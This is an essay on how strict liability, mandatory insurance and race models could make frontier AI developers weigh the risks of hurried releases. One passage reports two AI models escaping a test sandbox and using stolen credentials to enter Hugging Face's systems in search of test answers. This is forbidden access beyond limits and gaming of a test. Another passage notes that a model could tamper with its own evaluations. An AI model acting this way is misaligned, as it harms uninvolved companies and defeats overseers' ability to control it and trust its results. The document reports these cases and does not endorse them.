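# Liability and mandatory insurance as ways to make AI developers price racing risk

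## The release race and the basic terms of liability and insurance

Liability law and insurance are two old ways of making people pay for the risks they impose on others. Liability law lets an injured person claim money from whoever caused the injury, and insurance turns the risk of such a claim into a regular premium paid in advance. Legal scholars have proposed applying both to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They worry that competition to release models early leads these companies to take risks that fall mostly on other people.

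A frontier release happens when an AI developer opens a new top model to outsiders through an app, a paid programming interface or a download. Before that, staff and outside testers check the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and for signs that it acts against its developer's intentions. They add safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests, and test again. To move faster, a developer can shorten the testing, release the model with weaker safeguards, or use it inside the company before the safeguards are ready. Racing risk is the extra chance of harm from doing any of these things to stay ahead of rivals.

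### Hurried releases in 2025 and 2026

The best-known report of shortened testing is the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, but only days with o3, a more capable model from April 2025, according to the summary in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, who said testing had become less thorough, with fewer resources. The reported motive was to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. The sources are anonymous, and the testing times are hard to compare if the testers' tools have also improved, but shorter testing is what racing would produce.

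Competition may have hastened OpenAI's release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly declared an internal "code red" in response to Google's Gemini 3, paused side projects and moved teams to speed up development. The model came out on December 11, according to The Standard's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 after code red push to counter Google's Gemini 3*. Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the company had planned the launch for later in the month. Some employees apparently wanted more time to develop the model, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'*. However, an OpenAI executive told Fortune (2025) that the code red had helped but was not why the model came out that week, and that the work had taken many months. Selected customers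 had been trying the model for several weeks, which would mean it was finished before the code red. If competition brought the release forward at all, it was probably by days or weeks, and none of these reports shows that OpenAI dropped a safety test to meet the date.

Time pressure can also make the tests less trustworthy. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the safety report that accompanies the model) has a section on this problem. Under time pressure, staff had used the model to debug the software that evaluated it, so a model with hidden aims could in principle have interfered with its own results.

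AI models can also cause harm before they are released. Two AI researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, warned that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" for models running inside the laboratories, as reported by Gioino (2026) in *'We can't trust them completely'*. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, two OpenAI models broke out of their closed environment during an internal test in the summer of 2026 and reached the open internet through a previously unknown vulnerability. They then used stolen credentials to enter the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in search of the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan adds that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. Nolan's account does not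 blame haste for the escape, but it shows that a company with no part in a developer's experiment can bear some of the harm.

Developers sometimes hold back a model despite competition. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). But OpenAI had set that standard itself, and a rival with a lower one could have released a similar model.

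### Who gains and who bears the harm

Economists call a harm that falls on someone outside a transaction an externality. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has written much of the case for AI liability, applied the idea to AI in the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. When OpenAI sells a product, the customer's use of it may injure someone who had no say in the sale, and the price doesn't reflect that risk.

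Suppose, as a made-up example, that a developer would earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model two months early, and that skipping two months of tests would raise the chance of a $20 billion accident from 1 per cent to 5 per cent. The extra expected harm is 4 per cent of $20 billion, or $800 million. If outsiders bear all of it, the early release is profitable for the company but leaves society $300 million worse off. If the company expected to pay for the whole accident, it would wait. Managers who release early in the first case need not be reckless or malicious, since they may have correctly added up the company's own costs and benefits. The next section turns this comparison into a formula for the release date.

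Two things complicate the example. First, the developer does bear part of the harm, since an accident drives away customers and damages its reputation, and in the worst case would kill its managers along with everyone else. Weil told AXRP that people give their own deaths less weight than they should give the deaths of eight billion people. Second, outsiders may also gain from an early release, for instance if a model speeds up medical research, so a charge for harm alone could delay releases that are worth having. Weil answers in *Your AI Breaks It?* that customers who value a model will pay more for it, so liability slows a release only when the expected harm begins to rival the benefits. This holds for benefits that reach paying customers, but less well for benefits that spread to people who never buy anything.

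Lawsuits suit some externalities better than others. Exhaust fumes do a little harm to a great many people, so a fuel tax is more practical than having each of them sue every driver. When a driver hits a pedestrian, the harm is concentrated on an identifiable person, and a claim for damages works reasonably well. Weil wants AI developers to face the same sort of liability as that driver. A company that thinks releasing a model now carries a small chance of catastrophe would then have a reason to wait, say, six months for better tools for inspecting the model's inner workings.

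### Terms from liability law

The relevant branch of law is tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract. The person who sues is the plaintiff and the person sued is the defendant. Its liability rules differ mainly in what the plaintiff has to prove.

Under **negligence**, a defendant owes money only if they failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the injury. A driver who hits a cyclist while texting is negligent. The inquiry is usually narrow. Weil points out that a court will ask whether an SUV driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to others or whether the driver needed so large a vehicle. This gap is important for racing because the decision to release a model in March instead of September resembles the decision to make the trip. A developer that has run the customary tests may well have met its duty of care, even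 if its engineers expect the safeguards to fail. Negligence does cover some hurried releases, if the plaintiff can show that the developer skipped a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury.

Under **strict liability**, the defendant pays for the harm even if they took reasonable care. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite pays when a stone hits a passer-by, however carefully they laid the charge. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, meaning uncommon ones that create large risks even when done carefully. The rule interests people who worry about racing because, when care is no defence, the person who blasts has a reason to consider whether to blast at all, and when.

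Damages are the money the defendant pays. **Compensatory damages** are meant to restore the plaintiff to the position they would have been in without the injury, so the tiger's owner would pay the neighbour's hospital bills and lost wages, plus a sum for pain. **Punitive damages** are added to punish or deter. A drunk driver who speeds past a school and breaks one child's arm might owe them, since compensation for one broken arm reflects little of the danger the driver created. Under current US law, a plaintiff must generally show malice or recklessness to receive punitive damages, and the Constitution limits how far they may exceed the compensatory award.

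### Terms from insurance

The basic terms of car insurance also apply to insurance for AI developers. The **premium** is the price of the policy. The **deductible** is the part of each loss that the customer pays before the insurer pays anything. With a $500 deductible, a driver who causes $3,000 of damage to a parked car pays $500 and the insurer pays $2,500. The **policy limit** is the most that the insurer will pay, so a driver with a $100,000 limit who causes a $400,000 injury still owes $300,000. If the driver can't pay that amount, the victim isn't fully compensated. The same problem arises on a far larger scale when a developer's model causes a disaster. Weil told AXRP that, as he understood it, the largest policies have limits of around $10 billion.

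**Reinsurance** is insurance for insurers. A company that insures most of the cars in a city may pay another firm to cover part of its losses in case a hailstorm damages thousands of them. Insurers can least afford to keep losses that hit many customers at once, and a flaw in a widely used AI model could cause losses of that kind.

**Moral hazard** is the weakening of care when someone else bears the loss. A driver with full cover and no deductible has a little less reason to look twice before reversing out of a parking space. Insurance can therefore undo some of what liability achieves. If a developer paid the same premium however long it tested its models, a policy would remove most of the financial penalty for hurrying. Insurers try to counter this with deductibles, higher premiums for customers who have had accidents, and policy conditions. To apply this to AI, insurers would have to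 charge more to cover a model with two weeks of testing than the same model with three months of testing. Developers would then pay more for hurrying even before any accident, but only if insurers could tell the two cases apart.

### Why charge each developer separately

Many people in the industry say they would like the option of slowing down but cannot do it alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. Experts told Nolan that a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a situation in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to. An agreement among the developers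 is the obvious solution, but it would be legally dangerous in the United States.

An agreement among AI developers to pause could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the damage to competition, but they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal in themselves. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause looks much like one that limits output. Safety may not be an excuse, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, claiming that such bidding endangered the public. Firm commitments, compliance checks and consequences for defectors would help a pause hold, but they are also good evidence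 that an agreement exists. A firm that loses such a case can owe three times the actual loss in damages. A company that pauses on its own runs little antitrust risk because it has agreed with nobody, but Felstead thinks a lone pause would accomplish little.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the laboratories that working with competitors on safety would attract regulators. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably in public the same day. On September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They hope to represent all paying subscribers in the country, and say that the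 essay and the responses amounted to an illegal agreement that would leave them with less value for their money. Huamani (2026) sets out these events in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

That is an allegation, and public statements of support fall short of a contract to withhold products. The suit is informative mainly because it shows which kinds of restraint the plaintiffs oppose. They do not object to each company deciding for itself to slow down for safety, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption, but they do object to a "shortcut" in which companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover safety discussions, but that may be hard to get. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said that "there is no world" in which he would agree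 to such an exemption, and President Trump has rejected calls for regulation.

A charge on each developer stays on the permitted side of that line because each company compares its own expected bill with its own gain from being early, and chooses a date without consulting anyone. Unlike a pause by one company, the charge also applies to competitors within reach of the same courts, so a company that waits has some reason to expect that rushing will be expensive for them too. The government also doesn't need to know how to make a model safe, which Weil regards as the main advantage over detailed rules, since most of the expertise is inside the companies. But a charge does not guarantee a delay, because a developer that expects to earn more than it will owe can pay and release anyway. Imposing the charge also requires judges to extend existing tort law or legislators to pass a new law.

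The most direct way to make AI developers price the risk of racing is strict liability, under which a developer would owe compensation for harm its model causes even if it had followed every customary precaution. An insurance mandate would legally require the developer to carry a stated amount of liability cover, so it would pay a premium before release and victims would have someone able to pay them. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) outlines a proposal by Weil that combines the two. The required cover would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages would address risks that no insurer would take. Catastrophe bonds would bring in investors, who earn a high yield in ordinary years and lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. The yield they demand from a developer would put a price on the danger they see in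 its models.

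## How expected liability changes the date of a release

A developer that expects to pay for accidents does best to release its AI system once another month of testing would cost more in lost business than it would save in expected damages. The model below expresses this as a formula. Its figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real AI system.

### A formula for the release date

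Suppose a developer has a finished model and can hold it back for d months to test it and improve the safeguards. Each month of waiting costs v in business lost to rivals. If the developer releases at once, there is a probability p that the model causes an accident with harm H. Each month of testing removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, so after d months the probability is p·e^(−kd), where k measures how fast testing works. The developer expects to pay for a share s of the harm. This collectable share is 1 if the developer would pay for everything and 0 if it would pay for nothing, and it falls below 1 if, for example, the damages exceed what the company owns. The total expected cost is

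v·d + s·p·H·e^(−kd)

The first part rises with delay and the second part falls. The sum is lowest when a little more delay costs exactly as much as it saves, which happens when v = s·k·p·H·e^(−kd). Solving for d gives the best delay:

d = (1/k) · ln(s·k·p·H / v)

If the answer is negative, the developer releases immediately.

Suppose an immediate release carries a 1 per cent chance of a $100 billion accident, or $1 billion of expected harm. Let k be 0.5, so that each month of testing removes about 39 per cent of the remaining risk, and let v, the cost of a month's delay, be $200 million. With full liability (s = 1), the first month of testing saves the developer $393 million in expected damages, the second saves $239 million and the third saves $145 million. The developer waits until further testing would save less than the delay costs, which the formula puts at 1.8 months. By then the chance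 of an accident has fallen to 0.4 per cent.

A smaller collectable share, s, reduces each of those savings. At s = 0.5 the developer delays release by about two weeks. Below s = 0.4 it does not delay at all, because even the first day of testing costs more than it saves. A developer that expects to pay for 30 per cent of the harm would therefore release on the same day as one that expects to pay for nothing. The table shows how the delay depends on the share and on the cost of waiting.

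| Monthly cost of waiting (v) | Delay if s = 1 | Delay if s = 0.5 | Share of the harm above which the developer waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | 3.7 months | 2.3 months | 0.16 |
| $200 million | 1.8 months | 0.4 months | 0.4 |
| $1 billion | none | none | 2 (twice the harm) |

The row for $80 million shows what could happen if rivals face the same charge. Part of the $200 million cost of a month's delay is business that would go to a competitor with a similar model ready for sale. If the competitor also waits, customers have less reason to leave, and that cost might fall to $80 million. The developer then waits 3.7 months, and the chance of an accident drops to 0.16 per cent. A charge on every firm therefore delays each firm's release both by adding to its own expected bill and by leading its rivals to release later. In this example each effect happens to add 1.8 months. A charge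 on one company alone would produce only the first effect, as would a charge on all American companies if the relevant competitor were outside the jurisdiction of American courts.

If waiting costs a company $1 billion a month, even full liability does not delay the release. Waiting could cost that much if the company expects that whichever developer first reaches some level of capability will keep the market permanently.

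Because the formula is logarithmic, each doubling of the expected damages adds the same 1.4 months to the delay, so getting from 1.8 months to six would take an accident eight times as likely or eight times as costly. The delay also depends on how well testing works. If k were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the developer in the base case would not wait at all, since a month of testing would remove too little risk to be worth $200 million. Liability therefore doesn't encourage delays that do little to reduce risk, which is an advantage over a fixed pause if the developer's estimates of p and k are roughly right. An overconfident developer will underestimate p and release too soon.

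### Care, activity level and the Hand formula

The calculation so far assumes strict liability, under which the developer pays however careful it was. Under negligence, a court would have to decide whether two months of testing was enough. The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about a barge that broke loose. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L). Someone who skips a precaution is negligent if

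B < P·L

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so it is best to read P as the drop in probability from taking the precaution. In the base case, the second and third months of testing each cost $200 million. The second prevents $239 million of expected harm and the third prevents $145 million, so skipping the second month is negligent but skipping the third is not. A court that knew all of these figures would demand about the same delay that a strictly liable developer would choose.

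A real court would have to work out after an accident what another month of testing would have found, when most of the relevant knowledge is inside the company. It is also unclear whether the court should count the cost of delay to the developer or to society. If most of the $200 million that the developer loses from a month's delay would go to a rival, the delay costs society much less than it costs the developer, and a court that counted only the cost to society would ask for more testing.

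Even with a perfectly informed court, negligence and strict liability differ in who pays for the harm that remains after testing. After two months of testing, the expected harm is still about $370 million. Under negligence, the developer owes none of it because it took reasonable care. If the developer would earn $300 million from the release, it releases the model under negligence but withholds it under strict liability, because its expected liability would exceed its profit. If nobody else gains from the release, society is about $70 million better off without it.

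Economists distinguish the level of care, meaning how cautiously someone does something, from the activity level, meaning how much they do it. Under negligence, courts look mainly at care, as in Weil's example of the SUV. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that careful drivers then drive too much, because they have no reason to count the injuries they still cause when they decide how far to drive. If the drivers run taxis, their fares leave out the cost of those injuries, and passengers take too many rides. Strict liability corrects both problems because drivers pay for every accident and taxi fares rise to match. For a frontier developer, the activity level includes how many models it releases and how many people can use them. The release date involves both care and activity, so negligence applies to only some hurried releases.

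Shavell assumed that courts work without cost or error, and his result changes when victims can also prevent accidents. Drivers and pedestrians each have the right incentives only if they bear the whole loss, so no liability rule based on care and harm can get both exactly right. Strict liability is better when restraining the injurer's activity matters more than restraining the victim's. This is probably true when the victims never used a model and could do little to protect themselves from a disease it helped someone create. It is less clear when the victim is a business that gave an AI agent the password to its accounts.

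*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) also applies the distinction between care and activity to AI insurance. It concentrates on care because insurers find care harder to assess. It lists competition, along with firms' inability to pay and overconfidence, among the forces that push care away from its efficient level.

### Models of the AI race

Formal work on AI races began with a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety. Its score is capability minus safety, and the team with the highest score builds the technology first. A team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.6 scores 0.1 and loses to a team with capability 0.5 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.2. Each team can improve its chances of winning by cutting safety, which encourages the others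 to cut theirs. If there is a disaster, every team gets a payoff of zero, including those that were careful.

Later models differ in who bears the risk. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe developers pay an extra cost and move more slowly than unsafe ones, but each unsafe developer bears its own risk. This is closer to full liability, where a company that neglects safety pays for the resulting harm.

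Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows why this difference matters and adds liability explicitly. Two players compete to release a system worth V. The first to release pays a cost I and takes the whole prize if the system is safe, which has probability π. If the system is unsafe, both players lose D. Because a player suffers this loss whether it leads or follows, the size of the disaster doesn't affect its decision to go first, and it releases once V exceeds I/π.

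With made-up values of $10 billion for I, $100 billion for D and 90 per cent for π, a player will release once the system is worth about $11 billion. But counting its own expected share of the disaster, it loses money on any system worth less than about $22 billion. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", and it grows as the disaster gets larger. Players release in this range because each assumes that the other will if it doesn't.

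A liability that only the releasing player pays does not cancel out, and the threshold becomes (I + (1 − π)·liability)/π. With the same numbers, a liability of $100 billion raises the threshold to $22 billion, and one of $200 billion raises it to $33 billion. At $33 billion, a release leaves the two players together no worse off, which is why Tan's rule sets the liability at 2D. The factor is two because the model has two players who each lose D, and it would be larger if the calculation included everyone else. Tan accepts that nobody could put up such a sum against a global catastrophe, but smaller liabilities still raise the threshold. The release-date formula above also avoids the cancellation, because the developer pays for accidents that its own model causes but not for a rival's.

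Tan's model gives the value at which a player releases but leaves the best release date to future research. In its equation, a player pays the liability only if the system turns out to be unsafe, while the scheme Tan proposes would take the money from anyone who releases without a safety certificate, whether or not harm follows. That scheme would give developers a stronger reason to get certified than the equation implies, and a weaker reason to keep testing afterwards.

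In some models, the size of the danger does affect the race. Tan discusses work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. Their players choose whether to start racing, whereas Tan's are already in a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. Low risk sustains a perpetual race, while high risk rules one out. A slower pace is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities. Fear of disaster may therefore slow a race even without liability, if the firms can watch and respond to each other.

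*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also divides the pressure to race into three parts: impatience for future gains, harm that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. Liability for harm directly addresses only the second. Outside the AI debate, Baumann and Heine (2013) also considered how to address the contest. In *Innovation, Tort Law, and Competition*, they found that competition makes firms launch new products too early, and that courts may need to award more than compensation to slow them down.

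In Baumann and Heine's model, several firms race to invent a product, and the first to succeed gets the whole market. Each firm chooses how fast to work. Faster work costs more and leaves less time to find hidden defects, so the product is more likely to injure a buyer. Firms speed up when more rivals enter and slow down when damages rise. A firm also works faster when its rivals do, so when liability slows one firm, the others have less reason to hurry. This is why the delay is longer in the $80 million case above.

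With a single firm, damages equal to the harm lead to the best speed. With n firms, the best damages are a multiple of the harm:

multiple = 1 + (n − 1) · (expected profit) / (ε · expected harm)

The symbol ε is the percentage rise in the probability of injury when a firm works 1 per cent faster. If two firms race, each expects a profit from the race equal to half the expected harm, and ε is 1, damages should be 1.5 times the harm. Damages equal to the harm are too low because a firm that speeds up also reduces its rivals' expected profits, and compensating accident victims does not make it account for that loss.

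The release-date formula leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose $120 million of the developer's $200 million monthly loss goes to rivals, so a month's delay costs society only $80 million. The best delay for society is then 3.7 months. A developer that still loses $200 million a month will wait that long only if it expects to pay 2.5 times the harm.

These multiples depend on Baumann and Heine's assumption that the losers of a race get nothing, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell similar models at the same time, so a developer that comes second keeps much of its business. In Baumann and Heine's model, firms can also save money by slowing down, which the release-date formula omits. They give the example of a copier that Xerox rushed to develop in the early 1980s to meet Japanese competition. Xerox found a faulty wiring part when the copier was already in pilot production, and had to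 replace manufacturing equipment at a cost of more than $1 million. They also find that high damages matter less where a regulator can effectively block unsafe products before they go on sale.

All of these models assume that developers calculate their expected costs and benefits. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in a two-player race where the unsafe option was faster and its private risk varied. As the title indicates, falling behind drove players to choose unsafe development. A laboratory game is weak evidence about a company with lawyers and a board, but the result suggests that the same expected liability may restrain a leader more than a company trying to catch up.

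### Evidence on innovation and safety

No one has yet measured how liability changes the release date of an AI model. The closest evidence comes from medical devices. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2026) matched product liability lawsuits with the dates when leading device companies introduced new products. After lawsuits, both the sued companies and others selling the same category of device became less likely to introduce new products. They found no such decline in other categories and no slowdown in patenting. The companies apparently kept inventing but put fewer of their inventions on the market, which is roughly the response someone worried about racing would want. The results don't show whether the missing products would have been dangerous, or whether the companies used the time to make them safer.

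An earlier study, *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019), found a much broader effect in medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of a jaw implant, went bankrupt after widespread problems with its product. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. Silicone makers faced similar suits over breast implants. Suppliers of raw materials, alarmed by the litigation, began to withdraw from the whole implant market. The study compared US patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 per cent relative to the other devices. It also fell relative to implant patenting by foreign firms, which had better access to foreign suppliers, so a general loss of interest in implants is an unlikely explanation.

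The suppliers, including DuPont, did not reduce their patenting of polymers. Implants were a small part of their business that they could abandon cheaply. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implant, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, before subtracting any benefit from fewer failures.

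The implant case shows why it matters which company bears a charge. The suits reached companies that could not easily judge the danger and had little to lose by leaving the market. Galasso and Luo think something similar could happen in AI and robotics, where small companies depend on large suppliers of general-purpose inputs. A cloud provider that feared liability for its customers' models might refuse to serve small developers, and losing them would do little to slow the largest ones. Placing the charge on the company that chooses the release date avoids this problem.

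Moderate liability may even encourage research. Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared the liability insurance costs of large US manufacturers in the 1980s with their spending on research and development. Galasso and Luo describe the correlation as strongly positive and suggest this is because liability rewards companies for inventing safer products. At average liability costs, the effect raised research intensity by 15 per cent, but at very high costs it was negative. The 1993 data were a snapshot of different firms, so some of the pattern may reflect differences between industries. An earlier study by Galasso and Luo also suggests that liability can encourage research, since medical device patenting fell significantly in states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits.

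The strongest doubts concern safety. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, reviewed studies of three American industries in which litigation had grown sharply:

- **Small aircraft.** The industry's cost of defending and paying claims rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. Fatal accident rates had been falling for decades, and they fell more slowly after liability increased.
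- **Cars.** A statistical study of deaths from 1950 to 1988 found essentially no effect of liability. In five case studies of particular defects, including the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto, liability was never necessary for the improvement, although it may have brought some improvements sooner.
- **Vaccines.** Suits over the vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus went from an average of two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987. The vaccine stayed the same.

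Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge a weakness in these studies, which is that other causes of accidents were changing at the same time. The studies also measure safety over many years, so they would not detect a product released six months later with fewer defects. Even so, a large effect on safety should have shown up in at least one of them. Polinsky and Shavell attribute its absence to buyers, who avoid dangerous planes and cars, and to regulators, who already supervise the makers closely. In the release-date formula, such a company already expects to lose a great deal from an accident and has delayed its release for that reason, so adding damages delays the release only a little more.

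Liability can also make people less safe. A study that Polinsky and Shavell cite found that strict liability increased accidents in small aircraft because it depressed sales of new planes and left people flying older, more dangerous ones. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* raises the related concern that courts find it hard to judge the unfamiliar risks of new products, which may be safer overall than the old ones. If a new AI model has better safeguards than the one it replaces, holding it back keeps people on the worse model. Litigation also costs the two sides, on average, more than a dollar for every dollar that reaches the victim of a product accident.

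Polinsky and Shavell are sceptical about liability for harm to customers, but they think the case for it is stronger when a company injures strangers, who have no purchases to withdraw. A pizza parlour loses business if its food poisons customers, but probably not if its delivery drivers hit pedestrians. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion in the quarter of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989 to $23.6 billion in the next. This part of their argument rests on reasoning and examples, without accident statistics like those for planes and cars, but the argument fits frontier AI well. A developer whose model deletes its customers' files can expect to lose those customers, so it has a reason to test for that fault even if no court would make it pay. If the model helps someone break into a hospital's computers, the victims are patients who were never the developer's customers, and without liability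 the developer may lose very little.

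## Strict liability for frontier developers, in existing law and in bills

The hospital patients could already sue the developer under ordinary American tort law, but their case would be hard to win. Most of what legislators and campaigners have proposed since 2024 responds to the obstacles the patients would face.

### What a victim must prove today

Suppose criminals use a frontier model to break into a hospital's network, the intensive care monitors fail, and a patient dies. To win a negligence suit, the family has to show that the developer owed the patient a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that the patient would have lived if it had, and that the death was not too remote or unforeseeable a result (proximate cause).

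The family will probably struggle to prove a lack of care. It has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, such as an omitted filter, and the developer holds the relevant information. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, calls this "an impossible burden" in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). That overstates the problem a little, because a court can order a defendant to hand over documents. But the family has to defeat an early motion to dismiss before it sees most of them, and then pay experts to interpret them.

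A developer can lose a lawsuit even if it took the same precautions as its rivals. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. The paper argues that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, can carry legal weight for the same reason. That would help the victims of a race in which every developer had cut its testing, provided a written standard defined adequate testing.

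Causation is even harder to establish. The developer will argue that the criminals could have used another company's model, or ordinary hacking tools. A deliberate crime by someone else can also break the chain of proximate cause, unless the defendant should have guarded against that sort of crime. Frontier developers test their models for hacking ability and publish the results, so they would find it awkward to call a cyberattack unforeseeable.

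If an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) attacks the hospital without any criminal's help, the family no longer has to show that the developer is liable despite a criminal's actions, but it becomes harder to show that the harm was foreseeable. Herbosch (2025) notes in *Liability for AI Agents* that neither the developers of such systems nor the businesses using them can fully anticipate what the systems will do. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main US hacking law is little help because it requires proof of intent. Weil, whom Stanciuc quotes, fears that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that nobody would be held responsible under current law.

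The family could also sue under product liability, often described as strict liability, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products. But when the alleged defect is in the design, many states require the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, so much of the dispute is again about whether the manufacturer took enough care. American courts also haven't settled whether an AI model is a product. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which the court let a product liability claim proceed over a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a teenager's suicide. That decision did not establish that the chatbot was defective. The article also points out that AI systems can change after release and that several companies may have shaped them, so a plaintiff may not know which version was defective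 or which company to blame.

Even a successful claim may not cost the developer anything. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers use contracts with business customers to pass liability to smaller companies, which have little ability to test or fix the model. These contracts can't stop people who didn't sign them from suing the developer, but they can require the customer to repay whatever the developer loses in court. The cost then falls on a company that didn't choose the release date, much as the cost of the implant lawsuits fell on suppliers of raw materials.

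The release-date formula gives a rough idea of how much these obstacles matter. In the base case, the developer delays only if it expects to pay for more than 40 per cent of the harm. Suppose victims have a 50 per cent chance of proving carelessness and an independent 60 per cent chance of proving causation. The developer then expects to pay for 30 per cent of the harm, so it releases immediately. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, which raises the share to 60 per cent and delays the release by about three and a half weeks. The calculation slightly understates how much negligence liability encourages testing, because it leaves out that longer testing makes the developer less likely to lose in court.

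### The abnormally dangerous argument

A court could apply strict liability without waiting for a new statute, by treating frontier development like blasting. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that judges often follow, sets out the conditions for an abnormally dangerous activity. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

1. Developing and releasing frontier models creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm.
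2. The risk remains highly significant even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.
3. The activity is not in common use.
4. A frontier developer is therefore liable for the physical harm that results from this risk, however careful it was.

A risk can count as significant because the harm is likely or because it would be enormous, so a small chance of an engineered pandemic may be enough. A sceptical judge could object that dynamite has a long record of injuries, while fears of an AI catastrophe rest mostly on forecasts and laboratory tests. Developers' practice weakens that objection, because a company that tests every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons has clearly foreseen the danger.

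Opponents of strict liability can cite *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990). A tank car had leaked acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, in a rail yard near Chicago, and the railroad argued that shipping it through a city was abnormally dangerous. Judge Richard Posner disagreed because the leak came from carelessness, which negligence law could address. An AI developer could likewise argue that any accident came from a missed test, and that negligence law is therefore enough.

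But Posner also explained that strict liability is useful when more care would not prevent an accident, because it encourages people to move the activity, change it or do less of it. Frontier AI fits this case where no available test can reliably rule out a dangerous ability or a hidden aim, and the remaining precaution is to wait for better tests. The second premise is therefore most convincing for a developer that followed good industry practice and released the model anyway. If a developer skipped a standard test, negligence liability may be enough.

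**Common use.** Driving is dangerous, but it is too common to count as abnormally dangerous. The same may be true of AI, which more than a billion people use. The *Restatement* treats running a town's electricity lines as a common activity, even if a single company does it, because the lines reach almost every home. This weakens the usual reply that the dangerous activity is building and releasing frontier models, which only a handful of companies do. A plaintiff would have to distinguish the use of established models from the release of a new one whose abilities nobody fully understands. A judge could reasonably go either way, which makes this the weakest of the premises.

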